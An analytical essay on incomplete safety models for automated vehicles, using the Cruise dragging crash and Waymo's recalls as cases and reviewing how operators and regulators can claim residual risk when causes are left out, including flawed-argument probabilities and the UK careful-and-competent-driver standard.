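The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane into the next one, where oncoming traffic stopped her in front of a Nissan. While she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The Nissan hit her, and the taxi hit her 2.9 seconds later. At least 1.9 seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the taxi predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

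She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The taxi could still have avoided her by braking at once, but it sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped on top of her. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet if it had not detected a problem with its movement.

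The designers had left out at least two possibilities. A collision between other people could put somebody in the taxi's path, and somebody could be under the taxi after a crash. The pull-over was a fallback intended to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but the model of it omitted a hazard that pulling over could make much worse.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the crash for a collision from the side and therefore chose to pull over. It says the defect arises when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the taxi's path. That description may be too narrow, because Cruise's remote staff first saw the woman on the taxi's bonnet, according to Koopman. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated it so that the taxi would have stayed where it was. The recall did not address the taxi's failure to anticipate the first collision.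 NHTSA, which was investigating whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians, notes that Cruise said the recall concerned behaviour after a collision.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". After about three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, the company estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as much as Waymo's, would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks from this one omission alone.

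Staff called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but they were explaining why the software had not tracked the woman, and their comments do not establish that anybody considered the sequence before the crash and rejected it. It was therefore most likely left out because nobody had considered it, though the evidence is weaker than for Tempe. Cruise hired the law firm and the engineering consultancy that wrote the two reports. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law and policy, criticises the technical report for its heavy redactions, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

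A rule based on ranges could have prevented the dragging even if nobody had foreseen the Nissan's role. After a collision, the software could have assumed that a person might be anywhere around or under the vehicle until it had evidence otherwise. The taxi would then have stayed still however the pedestrian came to be there. Koopman recommends a similar rule, including a brief wait for remote staff after any crash. In this case staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving.

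Stationary Cruise taxis had blocked traffic and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly. Blocked roads are a reason for a taxi to leave and trapped pedestrians are a reason for it to stay, so the model must include both hazards before anyone can choose how long the taxi should wait.

The other rules would have helped less. One such crash would be expected only after tens of millions of miles of driving, so a clean record over a shorter distance would have been weak evidence. Tests of combined conditions could have found the defect only if the list of conditions had included a person under the car.

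### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's taxis mishandled school buses even though school buses were already in the model. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes taxis that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm, when children may still be crossing. The software could recognise and respond to the bus, but it did not always wait long enough.

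Waymo says in the same filing that it had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that the omitted factor was the interaction between two reasonable rules, one to stop for the bus and one not to block it, although the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Waymo's engineers had considered the two rules together.

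NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal school-bus passings, five of them after Waymo had written to the district on 5 November about software updates. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had repaired all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, and the NTSB is investigating one that occurred on 12 January 2026.

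Monitoring worked here in that people noticed the problem and Waymo changed the software, but the school district supplied much of the evidence, and the problem continued after the repair. A company that records an assumption as corrected should keep tracking the indicator, because the correction also depends on a model. Tests that combined a stopped bus with different waiting times and positions might have revealed the problem before release, at little risk to anyone.

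The 19 cases are difficult to turn into a rate without knowing how many stopped buses the taxis encountered and handled correctly. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that it would look for similar incidents and try to establish the scope of the problem. A rate per stopped bus would be far more useful for establishing that scope than a rate per mile.

Two recalls in 2026 also concerned conditions that the software handled badly. In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that on faster roads its vehicles might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be impassable. In July, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Some failed to recognise the zone, while others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second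 fault again looks like an interaction between two sensible aims.

Excluding flooded roads and freeway roadworks from the ODD would not have been enough, because a road can flood or new roadworks can be set up after the taxi has departed.

The school-bus recall was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, so the two later recalls bring the total to at least six. This total is a poor measure of danger because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them will have more recalls than one that does neither.

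Not every crash involves an omission. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. Until the NTSB determines the cause, we can't know whether the model left out a factor, and even a complete model can leave some accepted risk of hitting a pedestrian. The response after the crash avoided one of Cruise's mistakes. A remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, whereas Koopman found no indication that Cruise had called them.

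### How the omissions failed

| Omission | How it failed | What people knew beforehand | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5: large values of one variable | Valid until the rocket changed | The planned trajectory | A proof with stated ranges, a written operating limit or a realistic test |
| Uber: pedestrians away from crosswalks | Not considered in the path prediction | Operators routinely met them | A numerical estimate of how often they appear, or monitoring |
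| Uber: inattentive operators | Left out on a false premise | 18 operators had broken the phone policy | Monitoring |
| Cruise: a person under the car | Probably never considered | Unclear | A range that covers every position a person could be in |
| Waymo: a school bus that is still stopped | Probably an unexamined combination | Unclear before the first incidents | Tests of combinations, or monitoring |

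None of the six rules appears in every row. Monitoring suits the omissions that cause many harmless events before a harmful one, such as jaywalkers who cross safely. For Ariane and Cruise, the first clear sign was the accident itself, so the engineers needed a proof, a limit or a test beforehand. Estimating the risk from earlier crashes would not have revealed the omitted factor in any of the five accidents. Ariane 4's flights and Uber's 50,000 trips were clean records, but Ariane 4 followed a different trajectory from Ariane 5, and Uber's cars had an operator who could intervene.

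The classes also overlap more than the table suggests. The Ariane engineers had a reason that was valid for Ariane 4, but they had not analysed the values behind it, so an investigator could equally class it as poorly supported from the start. Uber's path prediction did not account for jaywalkers, although its operators were familiar with them. A team that had written down its assumptions and shown them to the operators would probably have found this omission quickly, without a sophisticated method for discovering hazards.

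### The omissions that caused no accident

A list of accidents cannot establish how often omissions lead to accidents, because investigators seldom write reports about omissions that caused no harm. Suppose that 100 systems each leave out 50 factors, and 5 of these 5,000 omissions each lead to a serious accident. Investigators publish five reports, each identifying an important omitted factor. In this case 0.1% of the omissions led to an accident, but a reader would see the same five reports if the systems had left out 50 factors in total and 10% of those omissions had led to accidents.

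Investigators who look for a missing factor after an accident will nearly always find one, whether the safety model was careless or excellent. If the model had included the whole chain of events with a realistic probability, the engineers would usually have acted to reduce the risk. The main exception is an accident from a risk that they knew about and accepted.

Ariane is a rare case in which we can see omissions that caused no failure. The engineers left three variables unprotected, and the board identified an error in only one of them. Even that omission had caused no failure on any Ariane 4 flight with the same type of unit. Without Ariane 5, it would have remained an unremarkable and successful way to save computer capacity.

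One way to correct for hindsight is to consider only what people knew before the event. Ariane 5's designers had its trajectory, and Uber's trainers had their dummies, so both omissions were foreseeable. Cruise is a harder case because the answer depends on how broadly the hazard is described. Few people would have listed "a Nissan hits a pedestrian, who lands in front of the taxi and ends up underneath" in advance, but many would have listed "somebody may be under the car after a collision". Critics tend to choose the broad description and companies the narrow one, but safety engineers should prefer the broad one because a single precaution covers every way it can happen.

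Accident reports can also make omissions look less harmful than they are. Nobody investigates most minor injuries or near misses, and a company that investigates its own crash has reasons to describe the missing factor as unusual. Cruise, for example, made its own estimate of how often its defect could recur.

Waymo's injury record is the best evidence that omissions are minor. Its injury total is low, so omitted factors cannot have added much to injury crashes in the conditions the record covers. By contrast, nuclear analysts once treated fire risk as negligible, and it now makes up a large share of some risk estimates. The two cases are compatible because Waymo has kept finding and correcting its omissions while its fleet drove. Its record supports the view that omissions stay minor when somebody looks for failures and repairs them, but it is weaker evidence about factors that everybody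 forgets.

It also matters whether "minor" describes the typical omission or the combined effect of all omissions. Suppose a model leaves out 1,000 factors, of which 999 each cause 0.001 injuries per ten million crossings and one causes 9. An engineer who checked one at random would almost certainly find it nearly harmless. But together the factors cause about 10 injuries, twice the delivery robot operator's limit. Both sides could cite this model in their favour, although only the total bears on whether the robot is safe enough.

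### Data that would settle the question

To measure how often omitted factors turn out to matter, companies would have to record each omission before release, with the reason for it and an estimate of the risk it adds. An independent body would keep the list and track every entry over a fixed distance travelled, including entries that never caused trouble. Researchers could then compare omissions justified by a small estimated risk with those justified by a proof, an ODD or a test, to see which kind of reason is most reliable.

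Researchers would also need to know how often each omitted factor occurred. If a model leaves out floods and its cars have never met one, that omission has not been tested. Suppose 300 omitted factors each occurred many times and leaving them out never caused harm. By the same rule of three that gives the failure-free distance for a fleet, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar omissions would cause harm under similar exposure. If 250 of the 300 factors had never occurred, only 50 omissions would have been tested, and the limit would rise to about 6%.

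A list of omissions would miss factors that nobody had thought of, so reviewers would also have to examine every injury crash, including those that never made the news, and decide whether its main cause was in the model, on the list or in neither. If omitted factors were decisive in 9 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, they would account for about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. Reviewers who know the outcome may find too many omissions, so some of them should use only documents from before release to judge a mix of omissions that contributed to crashes and omissions that did not.

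Within a year or two, such a study could give a useful answer about injuries, but not about the rarest and worst outcomes. For those, researchers would have to pool records from several companies. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an omission and let outsiders read their lists.

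## What an incomplete model allows one to claim about residual risk

Companies will not wait for such a study before they release their machines. For now, they have to make claims about residual risk without knowing how much their omissions matter. The total risk is the sum of two terms:

$$R = R_m + R_o.$$

Here $R_m$ is the residual risk from modelled causes, and $R_o = R_d + R_u$ is the risk from omitted causes, where $R_d$ comes from deliberate omissions and $R_u$ from unknown causes. Suppose the omitted causes injure 4 people per ten million crossings. If engineers improve the delivery robot until its modelled risk falls a hundredfold, from 1 injury to 0.01 over the same number of crossings, the total risk falls by only about a fifth, from 5 injuries to 4.01.

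Modelled risk can be low because the model omits a hazard. Leaving a hazard that causes 0.5 injuries out of the model lowers $R_m$ by 0.5 and raises $R_o$ by the same amount. A regulator who sees only $R_m$ therefore cannot tell whether a low value reflects a safe robot or an incomplete model.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Engineers who admit that their model may be wrong can try to put a number on their doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to do this for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has really calculated the chance on the condition that the argument is sound. If $X$ stands for the catastrophe and $A$ for a sound argument, the full probability is

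$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose engineers claim that a flight-control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically in any hour of flight. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7},$$

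which is about one in ten million, or a hundred times the claim. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both doubts and get a thousand times the claim.) About 99% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more refined calculation would hardly help. If the engineers improved their claim to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 1%.

The correction matters much less for modest claims. With the same two doubts, the possibility of a flawed argument would add 1 injury per ten million crossings to the delivery robot's risk, within the 3 its operator has left for unknown causes. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious omission seems optimistic for a robot on a city street. At 1 in 20, it would add 50 injuries per ten million crossings, ten times the operator's whole limit.

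Ord and colleagues accept that more doubt can mean a lower risk as well as a higher one, but a claim of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. They also argue that their method would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two doubts cancel. The robot's operator cannot use this argument, because a robot in front of a bus could plausibly hurt people in several ways.

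### Where the numbers could come from

Every safety model leaves something out, so if any omission counted as a flaw, the chance of a flaw would be 100%. The calculation is useful only if "flaw" means a mistake or omission large enough to make the claim false.

Ord and colleagues divide such flaws into failures of theory, of the model and of calculation. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers were capable physicists who understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high, but they neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

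Ord and colleagues use scientific papers and hospitals as evidence of how often flaws occur. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a life may depend on it. Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven needed about 30 steps to show that the machine was very unlikely to destroy the Earth. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far larger than the calculated risk of less than 2 in a billion per year.

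The Brookhaven analysis turned out to have a flaw, which was discovered after the accelerator had run for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. When two other researchers corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. So a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the chance of harm given a flaw may be very small.

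That chance is the harder of the two numbers to estimate, but physical limits can sometimes give an upper limit. If the toy robot ignored traffic completely, it would spend 4 seconds in the road on each crossing, and on a street with one car a minute it would get in a car's way on about 6% of crossings. A sensor flaw couldn't raise that rate much unless the robot stopped in the road, but 6% is far too high to be a useful limit.

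A company could at least use its own history to estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed. If serious flaws were later found in 3 of its 50 past arguments, it should start from about 6%, not 1 in 1,000. Even published proofs can have such flaws. For example, researchers found that the safe-distance formula for cars needed an extra condition.

These numbers are rough, and some people would rather not use them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, and have no alternative when they must decide. This is a good reply in the case of driverless cars, because keeping them off the road also puts people at risk if the cars would have been safer than human drivers.

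A precise risk estimate can leave out the largest source of doubt. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. That figure describes the risk only if the physics is right, and the chance that somebody has made a mistake is far greater than $10^{-40}$.

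### Two independent arguments

A second argument can restore most of a very low claim. Suppose the flight-control engineers have two arguments, each sufficient by itself and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail one time in a million, and the total risk is

$$10^{-9} + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-6} = 1.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

But if one flaw in ten is shared, both arguments fail about one time in 10,000, and the total risk is about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$. That is ten times lower than with a single argument but still eleven times the claimed risk.

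The later safety analysis for the Geneva accelerator combines arguments that have little in common. According to Ord and colleagues, it first argues that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately. If they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that did visible damage. Finally, if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The evidence from the stars would still hold if the theory of evaporation were wrong.

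Safety arguments for robots often share omissions. A proof and a simulation that use the same hazard list, for example, both leave out whatever the list omits. A record of real crossings complements the proof better than the simulation does, because the record does not depend on the list.

Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If the robot's model predicts that drivers will brake hard once per 10,000 crossings but they do so once per 1,000, nobody should trust its estimate for injuries.

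### Four standards and the unknown

What a company has to show depends on the standard it must meet. Four standards are common, and they treat unknown causes differently.

| Standard | What the company has to show | How unknown causes enter |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The remaining risk is low enough for society to accept | They count, but nobody has to give a figure |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safety measure would cost far more than it is worth | A measure usually gets no credit for preventing them |
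| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm than human drivers | They count once the fleet has driven far enough |
| Careful and competent driver | The system drives as safely as such a person | They count if they affect driving that somebody assesses |

The UN rules of June 2026 require an absence of unreasonable risk, but the draft that Sidley describes set no figure for it. During work on the official guidance, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared ODD shows that it is one. Manufacturers would then not have to treat every oddity as a danger. But the frequency of a problem that has appeared only once is not well known, so somebody would still have to decide what the vehicles do while engineers investigate.

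"As low as reasonably practicable" is a British standard, widely used for workplaces and industrial plants. A company has to adopt every safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The advantage is that the company cannot stop as soon as it reaches a target, but it will normally calculate the benefit from its model. In an invented example, a soft bumper for the robots costs £200,000 and prevents 1 modelled injury, valued at £50,000, over the life of the fleet. The cost is four times the benefit, so the company might reject the bumper. If the bumper would also prevent 3 injuries from causes nobody has thought of, the benefit is £200,000 and the bumper is worth buying. The calculation is therefore biased against general protections, such as soft bumpers and low speeds, which are the most useful against unknown causes.

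A positive risk balance avoids this because it compares total harm, including injuries whose causes nobody foresaw. But nobody knows the total at release. A lower total can also hide a transfer of risk. If human drivers kill 10 car occupants and 2 cyclists over a given distance, and automated cars kill 4 of each, deaths fall from 12 to 8 while deaths among cyclists double.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

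The Automated Vehicles Act combines two of these standards. It became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is in effect a positive risk balance.

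The draft statement, published on 17 June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. It lists ten principles, such as predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits the vehicle was designed for. Another principle is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which addresses the problem of the cyclists.

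The Department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local collision records are not always reliable, and the results would arrive too late for the decision to authorise. The Department instead chose behaviour that assessors can test. This resembles how the law treats people. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

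A great strength of the standard is that it can be applied even when the safety model is incomplete. A careful person does not drive through a red light, so a vehicle that does so has failed, whether or not the regulator knows about the billboard. But the Department also reasons that if vehicles show careful and competent behaviour, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference is more reliable for people than for software. An examiner can pass a person after a short drive because someone who handles a roundabout well almost certainly also knows not to drive off with a pedestrian under the car. Cruise's taxis handled ordinary traffic, but one of them still drove off with a pedestrian underneath it.

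The Department expects to cover much of this gap by monitoring, with an annual report on whether the fleet meets both aims. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the draft principles do not expressly cover data collection or monitoring. The Department deals with these elsewhere in its framework, so the objection is partly about where the rules should appear.

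The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, techUK, an industry body that supports the choice of behaviours over numbers, reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department would analyse the responses. Parliament still has to approve the statement, which BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the government to present in 2027.

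### A number with a reserve for omissions

An operator can state a risk limit and set part of it aside for what the model leaves out. For the delivery robot, this reserve is the 3 injuries per ten million crossings left for unknown causes. Without evidence to support that figure, the operator can only hope the reserve is large enough.

A short clean record can provide some of this evidence when the operator combines it with a safety argument. Let $D$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and suppose that a flaw adds $r$ injuries per crossing, where nobody knows $r$. After $n$ crossings without an injury, a large $r$ is unlikely because it would have shown itself, while a small $r$ does little harm. The average extra risk is at most

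$$\frac{D}{1-D} \times \frac{1}{e\,n},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$, because the product of $r$ and its chance of staying hidden, $r e^{-rn}$, is largest when $r = 1/n$. If $D$ is 10%, about 136,000 crossings bring this below 3 injuries per ten million. A hundred robots can complete them in a week. If $D$ is 50%, they need 1.2 million crossings, or two months.

This is much less than the 6 million crossings needed to support the limit from the record alone, but the reduction depends on trusting the argument. The result is also an average, which in the worst case for $D = 10\%$ combines a 96% chance of no extra injuries with a 4% chance of about 73 extra injuries per ten million crossings. An operator who reports only the average conceals the 4% chance, so it should report both and continue to count injuries.

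An operator making this kind of claim has to justify every number, including the one it assigns to its own doubt. Critics can object, without identifying a missing factor, that 10% doubt is too low for a company whose last three safety arguments all had serious flaws. The main attraction of the numerical approach is that it gives weight to omissions nobody can describe. Its main danger is that people will treat a guess as a measurement once it has gone through a formula.

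### A judgment with stated doubts

The operator can instead claim that the robot is acceptably safe within its ODD and publish the doubts that remain. It might write that it has not tested the camera against lit signs at every junction, and that it does not know how hard bus drivers brake for a robot. These doubts are more useful to an engineer than "10%", because the engineer can use them to decide what to test next. This approach also follows the Lewis committee's advice not to put numbers on things that nobody can quantify.

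But nobody can add such doubts together or easily prove the claim false. If the robots injure four people in a year, the operator can still call them acceptably safe, because it never stated how many injuries would be too many. The operator therefore needs to state at least some conditions under which it would withdraw its judgment.

The operator has to answer every defeater that somebody raises, but a doubt that nobody raises needs no answer, so in practice the burden of identifying unknown causes falls on reviewers. A regulator can shift some of that burden back to the operator by making it pay for a separate team to attack the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar, with one team that assesses the risk and another that tries to demonstrate it. The attackers may still have the same blind spots as the defenders, particularly if they come from the same industry.

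### Long service of a stable design

John Downer, who studies technology and risk, thinks that for the most demanding systems, neither a calculation nor a reviewed argument can show that the residual risk is acceptable. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) starts, as Butler and Finelli do, from the problem that nobody can test a system for long enough to show that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Engineers therefore test redundant parts separately and multiply their chances of failing. This works only if the parts fail independently and the tests resemble real service in every way that matters. No one can list all those ways, so the calculation needs the same completeness that safety models lack.

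In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the problem a "march of nines". To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand whatever might happen to it in that time. For each nine added to a reliability figure such as 99.99%, they have to understand events ten times as rare.

Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers investigated failures and near misses for decades, corrected what they found, and changed their designs slowly enough for the lessons to still apply. On his account, the calculations are accurate mainly because each new airliner closely resembles older ones with long records. Nuclear engineers cannot rely on this because reactors are too few and too varied to provide such a record. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that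 aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe.

Driverless cars lie in between. At 25 miles per hour, American human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours, so a car that matches them can fail fatally about 270 times as often as an aircraft system limited to one such failure per billion hours. Tests and calculations can therefore provide more of the evidence. A large fleet of nearly identical cars also accumulates experience quickly. But the companies change their software often, so the design is not stable. Waymo's injury record stayed steady through many updates, which suggests that claims about injury risk do not require a strictly stable design, but it is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes.

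Downer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change a proven design, and a newcomer cannot meet it with calculations alone. The rule is sensible for an airliner's controls. Applied strictly, however, it would have prevented the first jetliners, and the industry learned many of its lessons from crashes. It would also protect established companies from better competitors. Regulators would need a way to decide which changes are small, and Downer doubts that any rule can define this completely, so they would have to rely partly on the manufacturer's judgment. His article describes a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts, and an incident like that makes relying on the manufacturer uncomfortable.

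### Evidence that would decide between them

If Downer is right, safety calculations will be accurate for small changes to old designs and unreliable for new ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the predicted and observed failure rates of both kinds of design. If new designs also failed about as often as their makers predicted, the calculations would deserve more credit than Downer gives them. Concorde, which Downer discusses, is an obvious candidate, but so few flew that one crash completely changed the result.

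Car companies could provide better data by publishing an injury estimate before every major redesign and every small update, with a reserve for unforeseen injuries, and then reporting what happened. If the unforeseen injuries stayed within the reserve in 19 of 20 cases, regulators would have good reason to accept numerical claims. If they exceeded it in 12 of the 20, the numbers would be misleading, and a plain list of doubts would be more honest. Reviewers could test those lists in the same way, by checking how many later injuries had a cause that was on the list.

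Checking claims about very rare failures takes far more experience. If several companies claim that a certain failure happens once in a billion hours, there should be about 10 such failures in ten billion hours. If doubts about the arguments make the average risk a hundred times higher, there should be about 1,000. But a single flawed design might cause nearly all of them, and a small group of companies might not include such a design. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites the International Energy Agency's count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States at the end of 2025. If each drove 15 hours a day, they would take about 230 years to reach ten billion hours. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis by 2035, which would take between seven months and three years to reach the same total.
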